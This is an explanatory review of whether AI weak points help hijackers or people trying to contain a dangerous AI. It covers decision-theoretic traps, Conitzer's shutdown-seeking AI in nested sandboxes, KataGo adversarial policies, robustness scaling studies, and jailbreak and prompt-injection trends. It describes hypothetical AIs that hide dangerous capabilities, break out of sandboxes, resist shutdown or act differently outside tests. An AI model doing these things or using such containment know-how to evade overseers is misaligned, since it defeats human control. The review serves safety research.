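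This is the closest Casper comes to an input that stops an AI. But a hijacker could use the same weakness just as well, by replacing the proof that shuts the AI down with one that makes it attack someone. The method also works only on an AI that decides what to do by searching for proofs about itself. Today's language models can write long formal proofs, but they don't choose their actions that way. Casper suggests teaching an AI to reason this way, but admits that the teaching may not last.

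The other six weaknesses make an AI accept bad bets. For example, an agent that refuses to assume anything about unknown amounts of money could lose money by swapping envelopes. It holds one of two envelopes, each containing at least $8, and knows that one contains twice as much as the other. It reasons that the other envelope is equally likely to contain double or half as much as its own, and so is worth 25% more on average. It therefore pays $1 to swap, and the same reasoning then leads it to pay $1 to swap back. In another of Casper's examples, an agent has a reserve that doubles in value at every step as long as the agent pays a fixed upkeep cost. Waiting always looks better than using the reserve, so an agent that believes it has forever will never use it. A dangerous AI with this flaw might leave its resources unused indefinitely.

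Casper finds two general problems with using bad bets for containment. The first is that the AI has to follow the rules. The box game assumes that the agent takes one box and accepts what is in it, but a powerful AI could steal the money. Developers could give it an incentive to keep to the rules, and Casper argues that specifying one, though hard, is easier than aligning the AI with human goals in general. But relying on such an incentive weakens the case for the bets, because if people could reliably make a dangerous AI follow rules, they could presumably give it a rule to accept shutdown.

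Second, people could get the same result with a bribe. An AI takes these bets because it expects a reward, so people could offer it a real reward for giving up the same resources, which is simpler than tricking it with a paradox about infinity. An exploit has an advantage that Casper doesn't discuss, because nobody has to hand over a reward. In the box game, the predictor keeps the $3. This could matter if an AI wanted more than people could give it. But in either case the AI would have to trust the people making the offer, and it would have good reason not to.

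Knowing about a weakness can also help an AI overcome it. Casper notes that an AI with a good understanding of decision theory, perhaps from reading his paper, would be better able to do this. It might also build a successor without the flaw.

### Philosophical landmines

A commenter on *Pitfalls for AI Systems via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, the post in which Casper announced the paper, described a similar idea called "philosophical landmines". These are problems that are simple to state but would take infinite computation to solve, so an AI that tried to solve one would never finish. One example is Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves because it can't choose between two equally good piles of hay. Others include whether the AI is real or merely possible, and whether it is in a simulation. The commenter thought the best ones should stay unpublished because they could be humanity's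 last defence against an unfriendly AI. Turchin uses the same term for hard problems that may halt an AI forever.

Someone replied that an AI that could be stopped by such puzzles would probably be stopped by them without any help from people, so the AI to worry about is one that they don't significantly impede. This seems right for questions that any thoughtful AI would come across while reasoning about itself. By the time an AI became dangerous, it would have had plenty of chances to get stuck on whether it was in a simulation, and evidently it would have found a way to carry on. A simple limit on how long it thought about any one question would be enough.

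The reply is weaker against Casper's box game or an ordinary adversarial example. An AI won't meet a seller who can predict its choices unless somebody arranges it, and it can work for years without seeing one particular pattern of pixels. Weak points that someone has to search for or set up are therefore more promising for containment than famous puzzles.

The first commenter largely conceded the point, and put the chance that landmines would work at about 0.1%. They might still be worth trying if everything else had failed, but nobody should rely on them. The commenter added that an AI that withstood every landmine would be a very stable agent, and so more likely to stay aligned. But stability would equally help an AI keep bad goals. Casper agreed that some Achilles heels could be useful for containment, and repeated that bribes would be simpler for others.

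### Making an AI want to be switched off

An AI has a reason to get rid of most of the weaknesses described so far, because they stop it from getting what it wants. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), Vincent Conitzer, who helped devise the original box game, suggests avoiding this problem by making shutdown the AI's main goal. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson explored much the same idea earlier, calling it shutdown-seeking AI.

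The AI would also have a second goal, such as being helpful, to pursue while it couldn't switch itself off. Developers would run it inside two sandboxes (restricted computing environments), one within the other. The inner sandbox would be fairly weak and the outer one as strong as possible, with a simple, reliable off switch between them. An AI of ordinary ability couldn't reach the switch and would keep working, while one that had become dangerously capable would break out of the inner sandbox and switch itself off.

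The developers would build a way out of the inner sandbox for each capability that worried them. If they feared that the AI would gain unrestricted access to the web, they could set up a public website that would shut the AI down the first time it visited. If they feared that it would learn to manipulate people, they could let it reach the switch by solving puzzles about what other people are thinking. The puzzles would have to be easier than manipulating a real person. Conitzer describes the result as a kind of tripwire that the AI wants to trigger. An AI that wanted to survive would try to hide a dangerous new ability, but this one would use it to reach the switch.

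The AI also has to shut down quickly and without doing anything else. It might instead blow up the world to make sure that it was off, create other AIs to check that it stayed off, or spend months preparing so that its attempt couldn't fail. An AI that followed evidential decision theory might first help similar AIs shut down, because helping them would be evidence that they would help it. Conitzer suggests that developers might prevent this by specifying that the AI must shut itself down without help from other AIs. But training may not give an AI exactly the goal its developers intended, and an AI can appear to have the right goal in every test and then act differently elsewhere.

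Conitzer sets out assumptions under which the design would provably work. For every dangerous combination of capabilities, an AI must be able to reach the switch at some lower level of capability. Developers must test an AI between those two levels before they build a stronger one. That AI must press the switch at once, and the developers must then stop building stronger AIs. If all this holds, nobody builds the dangerous AI, because a weaker one shuts itself down first and development stops.

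Anticipating every dangerous capability is probably the hardest requirement. An AI might be unable to solve any of the puzzles or visit the website but still able to talk an engineer into something harmful by a method nobody had considered. The design would then do nothing until it was too late. Conitzer argues that the design could still be worth adding to other safety measures, since an AI might develop a capability that the developers foresaw before it developed one that they didn't.

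Developers would also have to take each shutdown seriously. If a company's expensive AI keeps switching itself off, the quickest way to get a working product is to make the switch harder to reach. Conitzer thinks it might make sense to restart the AI after studying what happened and finding good reasons to proceed. But if companies simply strengthen the inner sandbox each time, perhaps because their competitors are doing the same, they will eventually have an AI that can do serious harm before it can switch itself off.

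## The case that weak points will not last or will not matter

A very capable AI might find and fix its own weak points. Neither hijackers nor people trying to stop the AI could then use them. On this third view, weak points are both less dangerous and less useful for containment than they look. Some people reach a similar conclusion by arguing that competent agents don't let others exploit them, or that an AI can be safe despite its weak points if it avoids the inputs that trigger them.

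### Self-repair and successors

In the comments on *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, the author replies to the commenter who wanted to use exploits against dangerous AIs. The author expects that transformative AIs will eventually improve themselves until they are robust, if anyone can solve robustness in practice. People need exploits only once an AI is dangerous and deceptive, and the exploits stop working once it can repair itself, so they may be useful for only a short time. The post similarly argues that a well-meaning AI that could be hijacked through its weak points need not be a danger, especially if it can fix itself.

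An AI may be unable to remove its own weak points. According to the post, it is plausible that nobody will ever solve robustness. Even if a solution exists, an AI can't find its weak points by introspection. It has to search for them, as its developers do, and it may wrongly conclude that it has removed them. The post cites a 2017 experiment by Papernot and colleagues on adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks against it. The resulting networks resisted the usual attacks but still failed on inputs built to fool a different model.

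Retraining also takes computing power, which an escaped AI may not have, and it could change the AI's goals along with its flaws. Even a brief period of vulnerability could matter. If an AI is dangerous for six months before it can fix its weak points, that may be when people most need to stop it.

Flaws in reasoning may be easier to repair than flaws in perception. Casper argues that an agent with any minimally useful decision theory can recognise the theory's mistakes by using it to decide whether to keep it. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a genetic lesion causes both smoking and cancer. An agent that follows evidential decision theory would not smoke, because smoking is evidence of the lesion, even though abstaining does not remove it. According to Casper, such an agent would switch to causal decision theory if it could rewrite its own code before facing this choice.

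The repair helps only if the AI makes it early enough, as Casper's discussion of Newcomb's problem shows. In this puzzle, a reliable predictor puts $1 million in one box only if it expects the agent to leave a second box, containing $1,000, untouched. A causal agent takes both boxes, since its choice can't change what is already in them, and gets only $1,000. If it had foreseen the game, it would have rewritten itself beforehand to take only the first box. People who wanted to use a flaw like this would therefore have to keep the AI from foreseeing the game.

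An AI could also build a successor without the flaw. If developers planted a weakness with a special training procedure, the AI would have no reason to repeat that procedure. Casper concludes that most Achilles heels are unstable by default once an AI creates other systems, though he partly excepts corrigibility and an AI's belief that it is in a simulation. Vulnerability to ordinary adversarial examples may be harder to avoid passing on. Exploits often transfer between models, so an AI that trained its successor in the usual way might unintentionally give it the same weak points.

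### Whether competent agents avoid exploitation

Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an entry by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the example of someone who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. If this person will pay $50 for a taxi to each preferred city, they can spend $150 and end up where they started. A competent agent and its programmers would notice the money disappearing even if they knew no decision theory, and any training process that rewarded good results would discourage the trips.

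The Arbital entry concludes that people shouldn't expect to predict any large, specific inconsistency in a highly optimised agent, because the agent can also find any flaw simple enough for people to foresee, and would have reason to fix it if it were harmful enough to be worth noticing. This weakens the hope of containing an AI with Casper's losing bets. The entry allows for exceptions, since a flaw might do the agent no harm or training might happen to overlook it. Developers might also get a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on enormous amounts of computing power, then prevent it from modifying itself or building other agents.

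In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales examines a more formal version of the argument. He starts from expected utility. A coin toss that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails is worth £3 on average. Expected utility is the same kind of average, but it uses a measure of how much the agent wants each outcome instead of money.

Mathematicians have proved that an agent acts as if it were maximising expected utility whenever its preferences obey four rules:

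- Completeness: it can compare any two options, even if only to be indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when C is unlikely enough, and will keep B when C is likely enough.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does when both come with the same chance of getting some third thing instead.

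Bales rejects every step of the argument from competence. According to that argument, anyone who breaks one of these rules can be led through a series of trades to a guaranteed loss, as in the taxi example. A sufficiently advanced AI wouldn't let that happen, so it would obey the rules and act as if it were maximising expected utility. People could then use that to predict what it would do.

He begins with continuity. Nobody has found a series of trades that guarantees a loss for an agent that violates it. The closest example is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a risk of some outcome, whether that risk is 10%, 0.01% or arbitrarily small. That may be foolish, but the agent does get a lower risk for its penny. An advanced AI might even behave this way by design, if it regarded the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad.

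Bales also doubts that an advanced AI would make itself completely immune to such trades. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many of them decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when no director's own preferences are circular. With three directors, one majority may prefer X to Y, another Y to Z and a third Z to X. Boards still vote this way, presumably because the flaw rarely does much harm or because voting has other advantages. Greater intelligence might not help, since a more intelligent agent may have more complicated preferences, which are harder to keep consistent.

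Immunity to exploitation is only worth having if someone is likely to attack. The attacker has to know about the AI's inconsistent preferences, want to exploit them and have the means to do it. For example, someone who can't get hold of a rare mineral can't exploit an AI's circular preferences about it. The effort that goes into making an AI's preferences consistent could instead go into something more useful, such as teaching it to understand financial markets. Perfect consistency over a detailed picture of the world would take an impractical amount of computation, although an AI could approximate it.

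Bales also gives a reason why an AI might not want a more consistent successor. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A successor without these circular preferences has to lack one of them, and it might prefer A to C. The successor would then give up resources to get A instead of C, which the original AI would regard as a change for the worse. The successors Casper describes would lose flaws that their makers regard as mistakes, but an AI may not regard all of its inconsistencies as mistakes.

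"Exploitable" also has a narrow meaning in this argument, where it refers only to a guaranteed loss that comes from the structure of an agent's preferences. A perfectly consistent agent can still lose to a fraudster who gives it false information, an investor who knows more than it does or a government that threatens it. It can also have most of the weak points that researchers have found in AI. For example, an AI with perfectly ordered preferences can still misread a road sign, follow instructions hidden in an email or respond to a planted trigger.

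Finally, Bales points out that any behaviour can count as maximising expected utility. Someone who pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back seems to have circular preferences, but perhaps they wanted a banana first, a carrot next and an apple last. So saying that an AI maximises expected utility doesn't predict what it will do unless you also know what it wants.

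Bales accepts a weaker claim, that the pressure to be competent will push AIs towards consistency, especially in situations that are common and carry a serious risk of exploitation. He suggests that these might include most dealings with people, which would still count against using Casper's bets for containment. The pressure could be stronger between AIs if they can access each other's source code, a question he leaves open.

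But even this weaker claim gives little reason to expect an AI to lose weak points that do no harm until someone uses them. The taxi passenger loses $150 on every circuit and has plenty of chances to learn, but an AI may go through its whole training without meeting the one input that would halt it. If someone then uses that input, the halted AI can't learn from the experience, though its developers or other copies might.

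### Safety without robustness

Some alignment researchers argue that an AI doesn't need to handle every possible input well, because people don't either. A recovering gambler who knows he can't resist a casino can stay away from casinos, so the weakness does him no harm. An AI that understood its own weaknesses would have a similar reason to avoid inputs that would corrupt its judgement, whatever its goals, because bad judgement would make it worse at pursuing them. Chatbots are some evidence that weak points can be fairly harmless when nobody is looking for them. Most people who aren't trying to jailbreak a chatbot never come across a jailbreak, and the chatbot doesn't steer the conversation towards one.

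Critics reply that a more capable AI might do the steering itself. If it plans by searching for whatever scores highest on an internal measure of success, it will tend to find plans that the measure overrates. The problem of the fragile helper would then arise inside a single system. Defenders answer that this would happen to an AI that wanted high scores, but one that cared about the results and could think about how it was planning would have no reason to look for plans that fooled it. This seems right, but it assumes that developers can train an AI to care about the results.

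The argument is much weaker when somebody else chooses the situation. A gambler who avoids casinos may not see through a friend who invites him to dinner and then brings out a pack of cards. An AI agent that handles email has to read a message before it can tell whether the message is dangerous, so it needs a way to recognise hostile inputs, and an attacker can look for an input that fools the recogniser too. Researchers built detectors for adversarial images to protect image classifiers, but newer attacks got past them. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recall this history in *Position* and expect little better from recent methods that look inside a language model for signs that it is about to misbehave.

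Avoidance probably prevents many accidents and makes attacks more difficult. It could also make a dangerous AI harder to stop, because the AI would be wary of anything its overseers sent it. But the overseers, like an attacker, could disguise the input and choose when to send it.

### The comparison with cryptography

People who expect defenders to win eventually can point to cryptography. In the Second World War, the Allies and Germany each read many of the other's messages, yet AES, the current encryption standard, has withstood intense scrutiny since 2001. A decade or two of failed defences in machine learning therefore doesn't prove that the problem is unsolvable.

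However, a cipher's designers can state exactly what an attacker is allowed to see and what the attacker must not be able to work out, then estimate how much computation the best known attack would need. They can also make the key twice as hard to guess by adding one bit to it. Nobody knows how to do anything similar for "behave well". Rando and colleagues point out that "harmful" has no formal definition and that there is no natural limit on what an attacker can type. Researchers often ask another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, but that model can be wrong, and attackers can fool it too. A computer could search automatically for the worst input to an image classifier, but Rando and colleagues found that skilled people still came up with better attacks on language models than automated searches did, which makes it hard to estimate how much effort the best attack would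 take.

A precise definition may not be enough, though. Researchers working on image classifiers had one, for example that an attacker could change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. Rando and colleagues describe even this "toy" problem as largely unsolved after a decade.

Some researchers think jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because there are things a model should never say in any context, such as how to build a bomb. Rando and colleagues answer that a user can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. Hijacking may be easier to cover with a precise rule, since Rando and colleagues accept that it is often clear whether a prompt injection has worked, for instance whether the agent sent the attacker's email. A company could decide that its agent must never transfer money without a person's approval and enforce this with ordinary software outside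 the model. That wouldn't make the model robust, but it would stop some weak points from mattering. It only works for harmful actions that the company can list in advance and that the agent doesn't need to take on its own.

Even if defenders won in machine learning as they did in cryptography, attackers would have other options. *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, points out that attackers usually get past encryption by exploiting the software, computers and networks around it, and rarely by breaking the cipher. The essay predicts the same for machine learning. The Binance theft fits this pattern. If the essay is right, a model's own weak points matter less than they seem to, but hijacking remains a danger. People trying to stop a rogue AI might also have more success looking for ordinary security flaws in the machines it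 runs on.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used the model Claude Mythos Preview to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. They also found a better attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one. Neither result affected any system in use, so the example of AES still stands. But AI is evidently helping codebreakers, and it will presumably help people who attack AI as well.

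### What the view predicts

Weak points will disappear as AI improves only if robustness improves faster than capability. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* proposes measuring how quickly each improves as developers use larger models and more data. If robustness improves more slowly, the gap will widen. If they improve at a similar rate, the gap may stay about the same, and attackers will keep their present advantage. The tests also have to use new attacks, because a system that resists old ones may still be vulnerable.

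If self-repair works, then after a developer or an AI fixes one weak point, a fresh search should need much more effort to find the next, and eventually more than any realistic attacker can manage. If AIs can stay safe by avoiding bad inputs, they should still recognise hostile text after attackers have studied how they recognise it.

If the argument from competence is right, an AI should be hardest to exploit where being exploited means losing exactly what its training rewards. The board game Go is a good test of this because a Go program's only aim is to beat its opponent, so every weakness an opponent can use makes it lose games. FAR AI's researchers chose to attack Go programs partly because they expected these programs to be unusually hard to exploit.

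## Robustness trends in Go programs, image classifiers and scaling experiments

### A blind spot in a superhuman Go program

In 2022, KataGo was the strongest Go program anyone could download, and it played far better than the best humans. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, to beat it. They could run KataGo's neural network on any position, but they didn't use its weights. A Go program normally learns by playing itself. The adversary instead played frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so it became good at beating KataGo without becoming good at Go.

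Training their first adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's network playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. But KataGo usually searches before it moves, using its network's suggested moves and estimated chances of winning to explore how the game might continue. Searching only 32 positions was enough to defeat the trick, according to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. Looking one move ahead exposes the mistake, because the adversary can pass in reply and win at once.

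Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while the result was still open, and trained another adversary against it. Training the adversary took just under 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The new adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures it. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against ordinary KataGo searching 4,096 positions a move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. It won 82% of 50 games at a million positions a move, and 72% at 10 million, which takes over an hour a move on a powerful home computer. FAR AI's post, which predates the final version of the paper, gives 76% for 10 million positions.

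Extra search helped so little because KataGo evaluates the positions it explores with the same network, and the network misjudges these rings. For most of a typical game, the network estimated KataGo's chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. A search that relies on these estimates has to look ahead almost to the capture before it detects a problem. A commenter on FAR AI's article *Beyond the Board* suspected that later attacks work similarly, by delaying the damage until it is too far ahead for the network to foresee.

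The adversary loses to amateurs, but people can copy its trick. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. The adversary won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never played before. The expert did better, and often beat Leela Zero after a few games of trial and error.

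These results count against the argument that competent agents leave little to exploit. But KataGo had learned by playing itself, and an opponent with the same blind spot is unlikely to set the trap, so the weakness did little harm until someone looked for it.

### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with these rings. By May 2023, the original adversary almost never won. Wang and colleagues then extended the adversary's training by about half, and it won 47% of games against a repaired network that searched 4,096 positions per move.

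*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this repair and two other defences. One was an arms race, in which a copy of KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The other was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's type caused the weakness. Against each defence, a newly trained adversary won many games with some variant of the ring. The table combines these results with those of Wang and colleagues, and takes the 27% figure from FAR AI's summary in *Beyond the Board*.

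| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after the nine-round arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
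| Vision-transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversaries took much less computing power to train than the programs they beat. The last one in the arms race took 26% as much as its opponent. Another took less than 5% and won 81% of games when the defended program searched 512 positions a move, but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack, unrelated to rings, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. The adversary that used it took 6% of KataGo's computing power and won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 positions a move, though it also did worse against deeper searches.

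Tseng and colleagues conclude that the balance favours attackers. An attacker currently needs only one variant that the developers missed. But the defended programs rarely lost to an attack they had already trained on, and in the arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. If developers could find attacks with less computing power, they could train on many more, and Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection might make a Go program fully robust.

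The variants look much alike to people, and a novice can quickly learn to defend against them, but the networks seem to learn them more or less one at a time. Since the vision transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that it comes from learning through self-play. The weakness had survived 17 months of deliberate attempts to fix it by the last of these tests, though KataGo has had more than two years to improve since then and may be harder to beat now. An AI that tried to remove its own weak points might find it just as hard. Any that remained would make the AI harder to protect from hijackers but somewhat easier to stop.

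### Image classifiers

Progress on images is easier to track because researchers have used the same tests for years. FAR AI's 2023 post described a leading defence for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. A classifier using this defence labelled 74% of ordinary photographs correctly, but only 43% after an attacker changed each pixel by up to 4/255 of its range.

The gap has narrowed since then. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 classifier that scored 83.9% on ordinary photographs and 71% under changes of the same size. It had about a billion weights and was trained on about five billion examples. But undefended classifiers had already reached 91% on ordinary photographs by 2023, so robustness still meant lower accuracy on them. The robustness scores cover only small changes to pixels.

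Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, investigated how far more training could take this. They used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, such as horses and ships. The best classifiers get almost all of these right, but when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range, the record was about 71%. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes to resist such changes, using up to 100 million computer-generated pictures, and fitted formulas to the results. With training pictures of ideal quality, one of these formulas is

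L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the network does on a mixture of ordinary and attacked pictures. N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants. Increasing N or D reduces the loss by less and less, and never below E.

The researchers used the formulas to choose a better combination of network size and data, and set a new record of 73.7% accuracy under attack. But the formulas also predict that this accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level with the methods of 2024 would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end AI chips. The researchers' largest training runs used roughly a billionth of that. Better methods could reduce the computation needed, but simply building larger networks is not practical.

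Part of the problem is that the attacks made some of the test pictures unclear. Three members of the team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that the team's best network got wrong. They judged that 727 no longer clearly showed what the label said, and that some of these now looked like something else. If people got all the other pictures right, they would score about 90%, close to the predicted ceiling. Without those 727 pictures, the network scores 79.5% and people about 96.5%. The network trails people by about 17 points either way, though three people who worked on the study are a very small sample.

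### Whether larger language models are more robust

AI companies use formulas called scaling laws to predict how much a language model will improve when trained with more computing power. A scaling law for robustness would predict the model's error rate under attack in the same way. Suppose a model makes errors on 8% of ordinary inputs and 80% of attacked ones, and each tenfold increase in computing power halves the ordinary rate. After three increases, the ordinary rate is 1%. If the rate under attack falls by only a fifth each time, it will be 41%, which is 41 times the ordinary rate, up from ten times at the start. If it halves each time, it will be 10%, still ten times the ordinary rate. The gap will nearly close only if the rate under attack falls faster than the ordinary rate. For example, if it falls by three quarters each time, it will be 1.25%.

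When FAR AI proposed this comparison in 2023, it knew of no scaling laws for robustness. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) measured how robustness changes with scale. It tested two families of models, with 7.6 million to 14 billion weights, mostly on classification tasks such as spotting spam, where it is clear whether an attack has worked. The attacks added text to the input.

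Without defensive training, larger models were not reliably more robust. When models judged whether a film review was positive, an attack worked almost every time on the smallest model but less than 20% of the time on one with 12 billion weights. When they classified spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to attack than one about fifty times smaller. Size made no difference when they judged which of two words was longer.

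Extra computing power helped attackers much more consistently, even against models that had trained on attacks. That training was still very effective. On several tasks, five rounds cut the success rate of attacks from over 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more computing power overall, because each example takes more computation to process.

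Howe and colleagues worked out how much computing power an attacker needed to succeed 2% of the time, and how this changed as the defender used more computing power for training. They plotted both on logarithmic scales. If the slope of the line is s, then doubling the defender's computing power multiplies the amount the attacker needs by 2^s. The slope was below 1 at every model size, so attackers gain if both sides double their computing power. With a slope of 0.5, for example, a defender who used four times as much would only double the amount the attacker needed.

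But the lines also shifted in the defender's favour as models got larger. If that continues, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more resources than defending it. This is a long extrapolation from small models, and it assumes that the defender knows roughly what the attack will look like. Models trained against attack text at the end of an input did worse when the text came slightly earlier, though large ones kept most of their robustness. When the text came at the beginning, no model resisted reliably. A real attacker can choose where to put the text, so this weakness may matter more than the slope of the lines.

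*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measured the computing power needed to break models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. It found that the benefit of size depends on the attack, and it distinguished models that are more robust from those that merely cost more to attack. Higher costs would deter many criminals, but probably not a nation state trying to hijack a very capable AI.

### More time to think

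Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and developers can let them do this for longer. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether longer reasoning made two of the company's 2024 models, o1-preview and o1-mini, harder to attack. They didn't train the models on the attacks.

In one set of tests, an attacker tried to make a model give a particular wrong answer to a maths problem. For any fixed amount of attacker effort, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Attacks with instructions hidden in a web page also stopped working in most settings. Forty human testers tried to get o1-preview to break its rules. They needed an average of 11 attempts at the lowest of five reasoning settings, about 16 at each of the middle three, and 22.6 at the highest. Longer reasoning also generally makes a model better at ordinary tasks, whereas many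 other defences make it worse.

Longer reasoning helped much less with harmful requests, because it is often unclear whether a rule forbids an answer. An automated attacker usually needed only a few attempts to find a harmless-looking version of a request that still drew out related information. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law better with more time but can't fix a law full of loopholes. If they are right, longer reasoning should help more against hijacking, where the rules can be more precise, than against misuse.

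A model also has to do the extra reasoning for this to work. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less and therefore easier to fool, though o1-preview was much more resistant. A developer could watch for unusually short reasoning.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated some of these tests on 12 openly available models and found similar benefits. One model ignored about 35% of injected instructions when limited to 100 reasoning tokens (words or parts of words) and about 75% when allowed 16,000. Refusals of harmful requests barely changed.

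However, Wu and colleagues point out that OpenAI assumed in its tests that attackers can't see the reasoning. If they can, every extra token is another chance for the model to write something it shouldn't, such as a password. If each token independently has probability p of doing so, the chance that at least one of L tokens does is 1 − (1 − p)^L. When p is one in 10,000, that chance is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. When Wu and colleagues judged the reasoning instead of the final answer, one model's resistance to injected instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning got longer.

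An injected instruction that appears in a model's reasoning does no harm if the model then ignores it. But some agents use tools while reasoning, so they might carry out the instruction before they reach a final answer. Hiding the reasoning from the attacker wouldn't prevent that.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust, for instance from training on attacks. Similarly, KataGo's search easily corrected the network's mistake about passing but helped much less with the rings, which the network misjudged almost to the end. Longer reasoning may also start from a bad premise. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) describes it as unclear whether models use the extra time to resist manipulation, or whether attacks steer their reasoning towards harmful behaviour from early on.

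### When the target is more capable than the attacker

AIs may become harder to talk into misbehaving as they get more capable. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested this with more than 600 pairs of language models, in which one model tried to jailbreak the other. They first removed the attackers' safety training so that the attackers wouldn't refuse. The attackers used human testers' tactics, such as role-play and emotional appeals, and had up to 25 attempts at each harmful request.

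Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable models were better attackers and that most of the more capable targets were harder to jailbreak. They measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. They converted each score, and each attack's success rate, from a proportion p to ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. Their typical line for predicting an attack's converted success rate is 1.73δ − 0.79, where δ is the attacker's converted score minus the target's.

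According to this formula, an attacker succeeds with about 31% of requests against a target of equal capability. Panfilov and colleagues assume that a human expert would score 89.8% on the exam. The expert would then succeed about 11% of the time against a model that scored 95%, and about 2% of the time against one that scored 98%. The formula also implies that a model already in use becomes easier to jailbreak whenever someone releases a more capable one that attackers can download.

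Safety training can matter more than this gap. Four early Llama models from Meta were much harder to jailbreak than expected from their exam scores, perhaps because their training made them unusually ready to refuse. Later Llama models followed the general trend. The forecast for human attackers is also uncertain, because people can learn from one successful jailbreak and reuse it, which the study's four automated methods may not capture.

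The rule doesn't apply to every kind of attack. KataGo's adversary was far worse at Go than its target, but won because it had practised against copies of KataGo until it found a blind spot. Panfilov and colleagues' attackers had 25 attempts and relied mostly on persuasion. If an AI becomes much cleverer than people, its overseers will probably struggle to talk it into confessing or shutting down, and human hijackers will have the same difficulty persuading it. Both groups would do better with an automated search or help from an equally capable AI, but a search like the one that beat KataGo needs a copy of the target to practise on.

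## Robustness trends in deployed language models and agents

The best-defended AI products are much harder to break than they were in 2024, but testers still break them, and some companies' models still take little effort to break. The longest public record comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that had tested more than 30 advanced systems by the end of 2025. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, its testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system they tried.

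### From minutes to hours

The jailbroken models answered about as accurately as similar models with no safeguards. An expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack that made one leading model answer questions about biological misuse. For another, released six months later, the testers had to invent a new attack, which took over seven hours, about 40 times as long. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

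Seven hours is still only a working day, and an attacker can reuse the finished jailbreak until the developer blocks it. The comparison also covers only two models, in one of the areas that companies defend most heavily. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk about AISI's work, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. For the same kind of request, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours, depending on the developer. Davies adds that AISI's attacks become more sophisticated whenever defences improve. The later model therefore probably faced better attackers than the earlier one, and the fortyfold rise may understate the improvement in defences.

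AISI credits the improvement to companies' work on safeguards rather than to smarter models. When it compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks, the scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). A more capable model can be easier to attack if it can process a language or code that the weaker AI monitoring it cannot. Panfilov and colleagues found a stronger link between capability and resistance, but they used AI attackers, whereas AISI used attacks that people had developed in a large competition.

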